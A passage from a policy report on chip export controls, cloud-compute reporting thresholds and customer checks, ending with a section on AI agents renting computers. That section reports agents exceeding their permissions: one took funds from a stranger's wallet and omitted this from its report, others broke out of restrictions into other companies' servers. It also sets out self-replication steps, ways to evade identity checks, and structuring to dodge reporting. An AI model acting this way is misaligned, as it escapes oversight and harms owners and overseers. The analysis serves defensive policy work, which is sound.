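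The Chip Security Act appears close to passing. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported the next day that the bill includes the Act. It also reported that the bill was going to the House Rules Committee that day and then to both chambers for a final vote. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), so including the Act in this year's bill greatly improves the Act's chances. If the bill becomes law this month with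 the March deadline unchanged, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

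Nvidia has also built an optional program, described in December 2025, that data-center owners could install to monitor their GPUs' condition, power use and location. The program estimates location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia planned to offer the feature first on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. This is strong evidence that rough location checks are possible. But the program was designed for owners who want to monitor their own machines. It hasn't been proven against owners who want to fake their chips' location, and a smuggler would not install it if it were optional.

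### Paying people to report diversion

People who pack, move and store the servers may notice a fraud before anyone at headquarters does. In the Super Micro case, somebody made thousands of replica servers, rented the warehouse and put the real servers into unmarked boxes. One anonymous report can start a major case, as it did in Singapore.

A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. For $510 million worth of servers, the maximum civil penalty is twice their value, or just over $1 billion. A 10% reward would be about $100 million, enough to compete with almost anything smugglers could offer a warehouse worker to keep quiet.

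However, the government can pay such a reward only if it collects the fine, and a front company abroad may have no money left by then. A smaller guaranteed payment might persuade more people to come forward. Informants in China or Southeast Asia would also need a safe way to report, and investigators would have to sort through the false accusations that large rewards attract. Still, this is the only proposal that could expose a scheme before the first shipment, because an informant may already know about the plan.

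### Whether tracking would have exposed these cases

The tracking proposals would mostly have helped after the first servers went missing. If every exported chip had to pass a location check at its declared site within 30 days of delivery, the servers allegedly diverted in late April 2025 would have missed their deadline in late May, about three months before the August audit. By late May, more than $510 million worth of servers could already have been diverted.

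An alarm would have helped more with the earlier purchases. The Southeast Asian company's orders averaged about $104 million a month over two years. If the first diverted shipment had triggered an alarm after 30 days, and Super Micro had taken another 30 to investigate and stop deliveries, the group might have obtained around $200 million worth of servers instead of up to $2.5 billion. This assumes that someone outside the sales department received the alarm, since Liaw would presumably have tried to explain it away.

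| Proposal | Super Micro case | Aperia case in Singapore | Servers ordered with forged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and resale reports | No alarm until someone checked the machines | Perhaps an alarm, if Malaysian buyers tried to register the servers | No alarm, but easier recovery |
| Random inspection of working chips | On the first visit after diversion | On the first visit to the declared site | Usually too late |
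| Location check | About a month after delivery | About a month after the servers left, if the check could distinguish Malaysia from Singapore | Possible help in finding the servers |
| Reward for informants | Possibly before shipment | A tip-off did start the case, without a known reward | Little use, as few people may know |

The Singapore column shows another limit of reply times. Johor is so close to Singapore that a chip could cross the border without its replies slowing noticeably. The check would have detected a later move to China, but not necessarily the first false claim about the end user.

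Location checks also can't detect diversion when the chips never move. A company could install its servers where it promised and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet, which is why the November rule covers tenants and their parent companies. If governments track hardware more effectively, buyers who would have smuggled chips may switch to hidden rentals.

### Older chips, privacy and small buyers

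Most of these measures would apply only to future sales. The March version of the Chip Security Act covers chips when someone exports or transfers them, so a chip already abroad that stays with its owner would probably be exempt. Nvidia could offer its software to owners of older GPUs, but smugglers have no reason to install it. The rules would become more effective only as older chips wear out or become too outdated for large projects.

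A location check doesn't need access to a customer's data or models, and a result such as "within 300 kilometers of Singapore" reveals less than the delivery address the seller already has. Honest owners may still object to any system that contacts their machines from outside, and Nvidia's program also collects information about how the GPUs are running. Foreign customers may also worry that somebody abroad could later disable a chip that can report its location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any such backdoor. Beijing has since denounced the export bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

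A registry creates a different privacy risk, because it would show which companies own the most computing power and where they keep it. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want that list. The agency could reduce the risk by storing only the country and a code number for the owner in the registry, and keeping the full address separately.

Tracking every graphics card would make little sense. Students and gamers buy single cards from shops, and a rule that covered them would collect many names while barely affecting large AI projects. A registry could cover only data-center chips, or only owners of at least eight of them, but buyers could then split their orders, as some bank customers split cash transactions. Someone who wanted 1,000 H100s would need 143 straw buyers with seven each, and would then have to bring the cards together and install them in suitable servers. That is much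 harder than making one false end-user statement, but a well-funded smuggler could still do it, particularly if small sellers didn't question why many new customers were each ordering seven cards.

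## Reporting very large computing use to government

Egan and Heim propose that providers look closely only at customers who approach a set number of FLOP, and report the riskiest of them to the US government. This would avoid the expense of checking everyone. Lawmakers have since mostly required AI developers to report on themselves, which does little to expose a developer that wants to stay hidden.

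### Who would be checked

Egan and Heim would set the threshold at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. By one estimate GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so anyone using that much computing could afford the cost of reporting it. The government and the industry would review the threshold regularly. Better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, which would call for a lower threshold, while better defenses against misuse might justify a higher one.

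A customer who wants thousands of connected GPUs normally has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows the size of the order and can check the customer before the work starts. Other customers reach the threshold gradually, so the provider would keep a running total of their use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers would either stay far below the threshold or plan from the start to exceed it.

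The provider would report customers who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The profile could include companies on sanctions or export lists, directors with ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, and large data transfers to or from such a country. It could also include requests for much more computing than today's leading models need, though this would flag honest AI companies planning a larger model. None of the suggested signs concerns payment, so a customer with a stolen card might not match the profile.

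### Counting to 10²⁶ FLOP

Providers can work out the total from their billing records:

FLOP = GPUs × hours × 3,600 × operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chip's top speed that the customer's work achieves. If a customer rents 40,000 H100s at $3 per GPU-hour and runs them at 40% utilization, the total grows by about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. It reaches 10²⁶ after 73 days, when the customer has spent about $210 million. The table shows how much the dates depend on the assumed utilization.

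| Assumed utilization | Days to 50% warning | Days to 80% warning | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 49 | 78 | 98 |
| 40% | 37 | 59 | 73 |
| 100% | 15 | 23 | 29 |

A provider that assumes 100% utilization gets an upper limit on a customer's computing use, and will check some customers earlier than necessary. It can make a more accurate estimate by reading counters on the chips or measuring how much power they draw. Assumptions can change the estimate a lot. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilization, but a calculation using the same utilization and the chip's 16-bit speed gives about 38,000. An H100 can also do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a provider that assumes 16-bit work could count only about half the operations of a customer using 8-bit numbers.

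The total also covers more than one model. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much computing on the whole project as on the training itself, so a customer who has rented 10²⁶ FLOP may have trained a model with only a quarter to half of that.

### Four roles for providers

In 2024 Heim and colleagues, Egan among them, proposed that providers take on four roles in AI regulation: securing, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

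Securing means protecting customers' models and data from theft with guards, locked buildings and limits on who can access the machines. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

Record keeping means logging who rented which machines and for how long. The provider would usually keep these records to itself unless the law required it to hand them over. Investigators could then use them to trace a harmful model to a customer. This is the easiest role to add because providers already collect the data for billing and fraud prevention.

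Verification means comparing what customers say with what their machines do. A customer might, for example, claim to be training several small models when it is really training a single large one that must be reported. Large-scale training is recognizable because tens of thousands of GPUs stay steadily busy and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. In one test, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved. But researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Even at 95% accuracy, the software would misclassify 50 of every 1,000 jobs, and a mistaken report could put an honest company under investigation.

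Enforcement means slowing, refusing or cutting off service to a customer who breaks the rules. Providers can easily close an account, but they can't yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code.

All four roles depend on the provider being independent of the customer, but Google trains its models in its own data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, and suggest extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program. A front company that buys its own servers has no provider to report it, so a regulator would need another way to find them, such as a chip registry.

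### Duties on developers and duties on sellers

Laws differ in whether the developer or the seller of computing power has to report. The developer knows what it is training but may have reasons to conceal it. The seller usually can't see the model, but it knows how many GPU-hours it sold and who paid.

President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including how they protected the models and the results of safety tests. Companies that owned very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The order, since revoked, was also the basis for the requirement in Commerce's 2024 proposal to report foreign customers.

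The order's threshold for reporting a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. That is about 101,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at 40% utilization. An owner of 50,000 H100s would not have had to report them, although those chips could do the same computation in two months.

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed detailed duties on sellers of computing power. Operators of clusters above the same 10²⁰ threshold would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, defined as one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. They would also have had to record how the customer paid, ask about the business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the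 customer's machines promptly. They would have kept the records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general on request, but would not have had to file routine reports.

The European Union's AI Act makes developers responsible for reporting, and the companies that rent them GPUs don't have to notify anyone. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve GPUs well in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends that they will pass it.

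| Measure | Who must act | Threshold | Report to government | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, models | Developer | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training, security and test results | Revoked |
| 2023 US order, clusters | Cluster owner | 10²⁰ operations a second | Location and computing power | Revoked |
| 2023 US order, foreign customers | Provider | 10²⁶ FLOP | Customer and training | Revoked, rule never finished |
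| California's SB 1047 | Cluster operator | Enough to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model costing over $100 million | Records on request | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | Developer | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks | In force |
| Cloud Security Act | Provider | None | Voluntary report of suspected misuse | Introduced |

The last row is a June 2026 bill in Congress, the closest recent American proposal to the 2023 scheme. According to a press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), current law generally prohibits companies from giving customers' records to the government, so a provider that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. The bill would let providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Representative John Moolenaar, a cosponsor, says it would require providers to verify users' identities,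 but the summary in the same press release mentions only voluntary reports, which would still leave a provider little reason to report a profitable customer.

Other American measures mostly concern developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require twice-yearly audits of four leading AI companies, and PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another that would make developers report dangerous capabilities. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according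 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Two further bills would require data centers themselves to report. One would make AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint every year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The other would make operators disclose who owns each site and how much power and water it uses, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Edwards, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*, 2026). Fifty megawatts can run about 40,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling, so these reports could help the government find clusters able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a few months. Neither bill seems to require operators to say who rents the machines.

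Lawmakers also disagree about where to set the threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to a draft bill by Anthropic that treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. Sacks argues it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is reasonable for small companies, because 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million at $3 per H100-hour, which a well-funded startup can pay. But a higher threshold would miss capable models. By the same formula, DeepSeek's V3 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

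Reporting duties on sellers are more useful against fraud than duties on developers. A front company that has lied to its provider is unlikely to report honestly on its own model. The provider has less to hide, and the government could compare the provider's records with the developer's report, or notice that the developer hadn't filed one.

### Splitting one job among several providers

A customer could stay below a FLOP threshold by structuring, as bank customers do when they split large sums. Suppose providers must check customers at 10²⁶ FLOP and get a first warning at half that. A customer who needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP divides the work equally among four providers. Each supplies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and bills about $63 million, but none gets a warning because the customer has used only 30% of the threshold at each.

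Training on all four clusters at once is inefficient because the connections between them are slow. The customer avoids most of that problem by using the clusters one after another, because it then moves the partly trained model only three times. Heim and colleagues therefore advise providers to watch the rate of use as well as the total. With 40,000 H100s, the customer would finish its share at each provider in 22 days. But a provider can check the customer on the first day, when it can already calculate that a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days.

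Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting the work among providers gets harder as models grow. Each new generation typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above current models, a developer of the next generation would need more than ten large providers. This argument is good for a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP, but it doesn't apply to one just over the threshold, which needs only two providers. It also gets weaker if the threshold stays fixed while customers learn to do more with less computing.

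A customer could also open several accounts at one provider under different company names. Providers already look for customers who do this to get around their terms of service, and they can compare the accounts' owners, payment sources and network addresses. US law makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a bank report, even if the money was obtained legally. A similar law for computing would allow a customer to be charged for splitting purchases, but only after investigators had connected the accounts.

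### Sharing warnings among providers

Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to find customers who split their work among several providers. They point to private set intersection, which lets two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. In the example, each provider could list the beneficial owners of customers who had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The same owner would appear on all four lists, and the providers could then add up that owner's usage.

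The lists would match only if the customer named the same owner to each provider. Four front companies with four stand-in owners would produce no match, so shared warnings depend on the providers' identity checks. The method would also flag honest customers who use several clouds because one has no GPUs left or another is cheaper. Someone would have to ask these customers for an explanation, though a short one might be enough.

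Antitrust law is another obstacle. A list of who is buying how many GPUs would help a competitor's sales team, and providers could use it to divide up customers or keep prices high. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that a well-designed system for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the address of a malicious server is much less sensitive than a customer's $63 million order. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance, or Congress to protect the sharing by law. Alternatively, each provider could report its totals to a government agency, which could add them up without revealing providers' customers to each other.

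This would still raise privacy problems, especially across borders. European courts have twice struck down agreements for transferring personal data to the United States, and a European customer may not want its provider to report to Washington. Heim and colleagues suggest that if the customer's country is an ally, providers could report to that country's government, which would then share some information with the United States.

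Even a provider that shares all its information can't see much of what customers do. Some providers offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide the customer's data and code even from the provider. The provider can still work out the total FLOP from chip-hours and power use, but it can't inspect the model. Heim and colleagues hope that the same hardware could eventually let customers prove facts about their work, such as which data they used, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

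Sharing information about ordinary fraud would be easier. Heim and colleagues report that providers already exchange some records with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit risk. A warning that someone used a particular stolen card or forged passport doesn't reveal an honest customer's business plans, and another provider can act on it immediately.

### Whether FLOP reports would expose fraud

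A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed every recorded theft of cloud computing, including Ho's. A lower threshold would cover thefts, but also many more honest customers. The table shows how many customers could cross each threshold in a month at a cloud with a million H100s, if all the chips ran constantly at 40% utilization and each customer used just enough to cross it.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Rent at $3 per H100-hour | Most customers who could cross it in a month |
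|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $211 million | 10 |
| 10²⁵ | $21 million | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | 1,000 |
| 10²³ | $211,000 | 10,000 |
| 10²² | $21,000 | 100,000 |

The real numbers would be lower, because a few customers use most of the computing. Still, a threshold low enough to cover a $21,000 theft could produce up to 100,000 reports a month from one cloud. At an hour each, handling them would take more than 600 full-time workers. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, while the 2024 federal budget funded 350 staff at FinCEN, or one for every 13,000 reports. Police and other agencies search those reports too, but nobody can investigate most of them. Egan and Heim reject a low threshold because it would collect too much information to be useful and would burden the industry.

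A low threshold would also trigger reports too late, because a thief who reached 10²⁴ FLOP would already have cost the provider about $2.1 million. And it would miss much of today's account hijacking, because hijackers often use finished AI models that providers bill by the token. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider, and the customer doesn't rent chips, so there are no chip-hours to count.

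Reports based on FLOP are better suited to detecting front companies, which can afford to use computing on a large scale. But a company that rents 1,000 H100s for a year at $26 million uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 12% of the higher threshold. The government would learn about it only if the threshold were near 10²⁵ FLOP, and would then have to pick it out from perhaps a hundred customers a month at each large cloud provider. Officials could examine that many individually, especially if providers had already identified who owns each customer.

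### Warnings about sudden growth

Egan and Heim propose that providers watch customers near the threshold for orders that exceed their stated needs. The same check works at a much smaller scale if it alerts the provider's own staff instead of the government.

A new account might spend $20 a day for two weeks and then start 64 H100s, at $4,608 a day. This is far below any reporting threshold but 230 times the account's usual spending. If the provider pauses the machines after an hour to check the customer, a theft costs it only $192.

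The reviews would be manageable. Suppose a provider opens 10,000 accounts a month and 2% of them grow this suddenly. Reviewing those 200 accounts at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours. If 20 belong to thieves, the provider also interrupts 180 honest customers, many of them startups launching a product. It could let customers under review keep the machines they already have while it decides whether to give them more.

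Asking for an explanation is not enough, since Ho and Parks both persuaded providers to trust them. A better rule would stop an account from growing until a large payment has cleared and someone has confirmed it with the cardholder, using contact details the customer didn't supply. For an established account, the provider can compare spending with the account's history. A company that normally spends $1,000 a day should get a phone call if it spends $100,000 in a day, even if its identity documents are perfect.

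These warnings do little against a front company that contracts for 1,000 GPUs and uses exactly that many from the first day. A card thief who learns the rule can also increase their use more slowly, but each extra week gives the cardholder another chance to notice the charges.

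## When the buyer is an AI agent

AI agents already buy things for people who have given them access to a card, a wallet or a cloud account. Most of these purchases are harmless, but an agent can also spend money that nobody meant it to spend, and researchers worry that one might rent computers to run copies of itself. Identity checks are one proposed way to prevent this, because an agent has no passport or face to check and the law doesn't recognize it as a person. The checks would work only if the agent had to apply in its own name and couldn't find a person to apply for it.

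### Why an agent might rent computers

A company can normally stop a misbehaving model by shutting down the machines it runs on. If a copy were also running on a server at another provider, the company would have to find that server and get the provider to switch it off. An agent with copies at ten providers could lose nine and start again from the tenth.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from April 2025, divides such an escape into four steps. The agent has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money or computing power, start a working copy on new machines, and keep it running while people try to regain control. Checks on buyers affect only the second step. An agent built on a model that anyone can download can skip the first.

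Running copies of a model is expensive. An eight-H100 server, which can hold a 70-billion-parameter model, rents for about $17,000 a month at the November market rate, so 100 of them would cost $1.7 million a month. Each server could work on many tasks at once, but a leading model would probably need more hardware per copy. The agent would also have to keep earning or stealing money, since providers shut off machines when customers stop paying.

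Egan and Heim wanted providers to keep such agents out by accepting only legitimate legal entities, but the rest of their scheme sets a high threshold for training and doesn't cover running finished models. At 40% of its top speed, an eight-H100 server performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would take about 12,000 of these servers, so an agent running a few hundred copies of itself would stay far below the threshold. To keep such an agent out, providers would have to check ordinary customers at sign-up.

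### What tests of AI models have found

RepliBench contains 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, a model has to open an AWS account, using simulated emails and text messages. In another, it has to produce a fake ID and a matching selfie to fool a simple identity check. RepliBench tested seven models, mostly with simulated services and always in a closed environment.

The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. This measure is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. An agent that can keep trying may need only one success, but a seller can limit how often an applicant retries.

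Models were good at navigating providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, often because the ID cards they drew looked nothing like real ones. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that models would have great difficulty using ordinary financial services without human help. It also expected scores on this task to rise substantially, because better image generators came out soon after the tests.

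The UK AI Security Institute tested newer models for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in the summer of 2025. The newer models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of the four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. The Institute thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no evidence of one trying to copy itself unprompted.

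These results are now out of date. The Institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, but its results by step don't show whether any model passed the identity check. Criminals had already opened bank accounts with AI-generated IDs before RepliBench appeared, so the models' crude forgeries are little reassurance. The scores may also have been too low at the time, because some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and others identified the test as a simulation and refused to continue. But the simulated identity check was simple, and an agent that could pass it might still fail a good commercial check that tests for a live face.

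### Whether a lack of legal standing would stop an agent

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, concluded in November 2024 that a lack of legal standing would not decisively prevent an AI system from obtaining GPUs. This is more plausible for a few GPUs than for thousands, because large orders usually go through a sales team and end in a contract, which an agent can't validly sign for itself. GPUs are also much scarcer than they were in 2024, so providers can be choosier about customers. A provider that discovered it was hosting an AI agent could close the account the same day, and the agent would have to find new machines in a market where honest buyers struggle to get them. Governments would probably demand stricter checks after the first public case.

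A model inside an AI company may not need to buy GPUs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found in 2026 that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. These companies control some of the largest collections of GPUs, and a model already running on them doesn't go through a customer check, so only the company's own security and monitoring could stop it.

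Starting such a deployment is much easier than keeping it running. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR judges that surviving a determined effort to shut them down appears well beyond the agents' observed abilities. Twenty-one cases come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on new models, and all 21 are from Anthropic's. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR warns that it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

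### Agents that spent money in 2026

At least one AI agent bought far more computing power in 2026 than its job required. In May, an agent with access to its operator's AWS account set out to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practice internet engineering. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent started five large servers and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours, although a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the work. The operator asked the community for donations, and AWS later reduced the bill by 71%, to $1,894.

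The bill came to $272 an hour, which is too much for the servers alone. They had no GPUs, and even an AWS server with eight A100s costs only about $33 an hour. Lan Tian (2026) discusses wasted network traffic in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, a blog account of the incident. AWS also charges for traffic, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, limiting the number of servers would have prevented only part of the loss, and a cap on total spending would have worked better. With Runpod's default cap of $80 an hour, the day would have cost at most $1,920.

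An identity check would have made no difference here, because the account belonged to a real customer who had given the agent access to it. AWS's quota for new accounts might have helped. The five servers had 240 virtual processors in total, while AWS's European Sovereign Cloud initially limits new customers to five virtual processors for ordinary machines. The operator's account presumably had a much higher quota already.

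Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, describes a second case. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent did so, but it also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had changed. This is one person's anecdote on a community blog, but it suggests that a user may not know a task could involve a purchase.

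OpenAI's agents caused more serious incidents, but the publicly described ones involved breaking in or taking money, and none involved renting computers. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a research model that had to get a cryptocurrency app running on a test network on June 26. The model had no money for the network's fees and failed to get free tokens, so it checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were publicly known. It found one with enough tokens and used them to pay. The tokens had little real value, but the model had no permission to spend them, and it left the payment out of its final report.

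OpenAI discovered the payment three months later, on September 25. If the model had rented a server on OpenAI's account, an invoice might have revealed it sooner, but the money came from a stranger's wallet. OpenAI considered the main risk to be that the model had relied on its own view of what was harmless instead of getting the owner's permission. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the model described the funds in its written reasoning as "effectively abandoned."

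In July, OpenAI's agents got past internet restrictions during security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on the company's servers without paying, much as an account hijacker does. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) also lists Modal, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, among the companies breached. It reports that no agents left OpenAI's network, so they apparently kept running on OpenAI's own machines while they accessed the other companies' systems.

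By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them months after they happened. No public account from 2026 seems to describe an agent renting computers in its own name or to run copies of itself. The two agents that bought cloud services beyond what their users wanted did so for people who could lawfully buy them.

### Agents that buy with permission

More AI agents are gaining the ability to spend money. The UK AI Security Institute examined over 1,000 public tools that connect AI models to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let models carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. Sellers will therefore have to deal with many agents that are legitimate buyers.

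If a researcher asks an agent to rent eight H100s and gives it their password, the provider can't tell whether the researcher, the agent or a thief is placing the order. Giving the agent a separate access key is safer because the provider can log the agent's actions separately, limit what the key can buy, and cancel it without locking out the researcher.

Some newer payment schemes add a signed permission. The researcher approves a message saying, for example, that the agent may spend up to $500 at this provider before Sunday night, and the researcher's payment app signs it with a secret key. The provider or the payment company checks the signature and refuses any order above the limit. At $3 per GPU-hour, $500 pays for eight H100s for almost 21 hours.

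The signature proves that somebody used the researcher's key to approve those limits. It doesn't prove that the researcher read them, and if the agent can use the key by itself, it isn't evidence that the researcher approved anything. The wording of the limits also matters, since permission to buy "whatever the job needs" would arguably have covered the five servers in the DN42 case, but a $20 limit would not have.

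#### Cards and stablecoins

Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes for agents in 2025. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that sellers can distinguish them from unknown bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them a substitute card number that works only within the limits the cardholder has permitted. In both schemes, the agent acts for a cardholder whom a bank has already checked, so the seller has a person to hold responsible. But a GPU provider can't learn from either scheme what the agent will do with the machines. Both schemes also depend on the card having been enrolled by its rightful holder, and thieves already use intercepted passwords to load stolen cards into digital wallets.

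Stablecoin schemes usually verify less. In x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, the seller's server replies to a request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment. The seller or a payment service then checks that the signature is valid and the wallet has enough money. These checks show that the agent controls the wallet, but not that it has the owner's permission. OpenAI's model could make valid payments from a stranger's wallet because it had the recovery phrase.

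#### What the proposed rule on stablecoin issuers would add

In June 2026, the Treasury and four banking regulators proposed that American stablecoin issuers verify their account holders' identities much as banks do. Issuers would have to run a customer identification program, record how they verified each customer, and compare names with government lists of terrorists (FinCEN, 2026). They currently count as money transmitters, which have to verify identities only for certain activities. The public could comment until August 21.

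The proposal applies to accounts held with the issuer, but most people who pay with stablecoins don't have one. Many issuers deal directly with a few exchanges and other large companies, which pass the coins on to everyone else. Regulators call these later dealings the secondary market, and their examples include a person sending stablecoins from a self-hosted wallet to a vendor. An agent paying a GPU provider from such a wallet would be doing the same, so the proposal wouldn't require the issuer to find out who was behind the payment.

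The rule could still help investigators, who might trace the coins to a company that the issuer had identified, and then to one of that company's customers. Issuers can also block transactions through the software that controls a coin, so they could freeze a wallet after someone had linked it to a theft. Both remedies come after the purchase, so a GPU provider that wants to know beforehand who is paying in stablecoins has to check for itself, as Runpod does by requiring KYC verification before a first cryptocurrency payment.

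### Which checks an accomplice removes

An agent acting alone has the most trouble with checks that require a body or a legal identity. It can't visit an office with a passport, open a bank account in its own name, or accept responsibility for a debt. A human accomplice can do all three, and might do so for money or because they believe the customer is an ordinary employer. The models tested in RepliBench had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, so an agent might be able to recruit help as well.

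| Check | Agent acting alone | Agent with a human accomplice |
|---|---|---|
| Email code, phone code and CAPTCHA | Weak barrier | No barrier |
| Photo of an ID with a selfie | Weaker as image generators improve | No barrier, because the ID and face are real |
| In-person or bank-verified identity | Strong barrier, unless the agent uses someone else's account | The accomplice passes, but the provider has a real name |
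| A person liable for the account | Strong barrier | The accomplice takes the risk |
| Slow quota growth | Limits the damage | Still limits each account |
| Monitoring of use, and the power to shut it down | Works if the provider notices | Works if the provider notices |

The accomplice's real name is still useful, because a court may be able to make that person pay. Someone who would lend an account for $100 may refuse after learning that they would owe the provider $17,000 a month.

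Slow quota growth is useful even when the provider doesn't know who or what the customer is. Suppose a provider starts each customer with eight H100s and doubles the quota after every month of paid bills. A customer would reach 512 GPUs after six months, having paid about $1.07 million at the November market rate. An agent that relied on stolen cards would probably face chargebacks before then.

But an agent doesn't need 512 connected GPUs just to run copies of itself. Sixty-four accounts with eight GPUs each would work just as well, and it could have them in the first month. A quota therefore restrains such an agent only if the provider also limits how many accounts one person can open. If each verified person could open only one account, the agent would need 64 accomplices, any of whom might ask for more money or go to the police.
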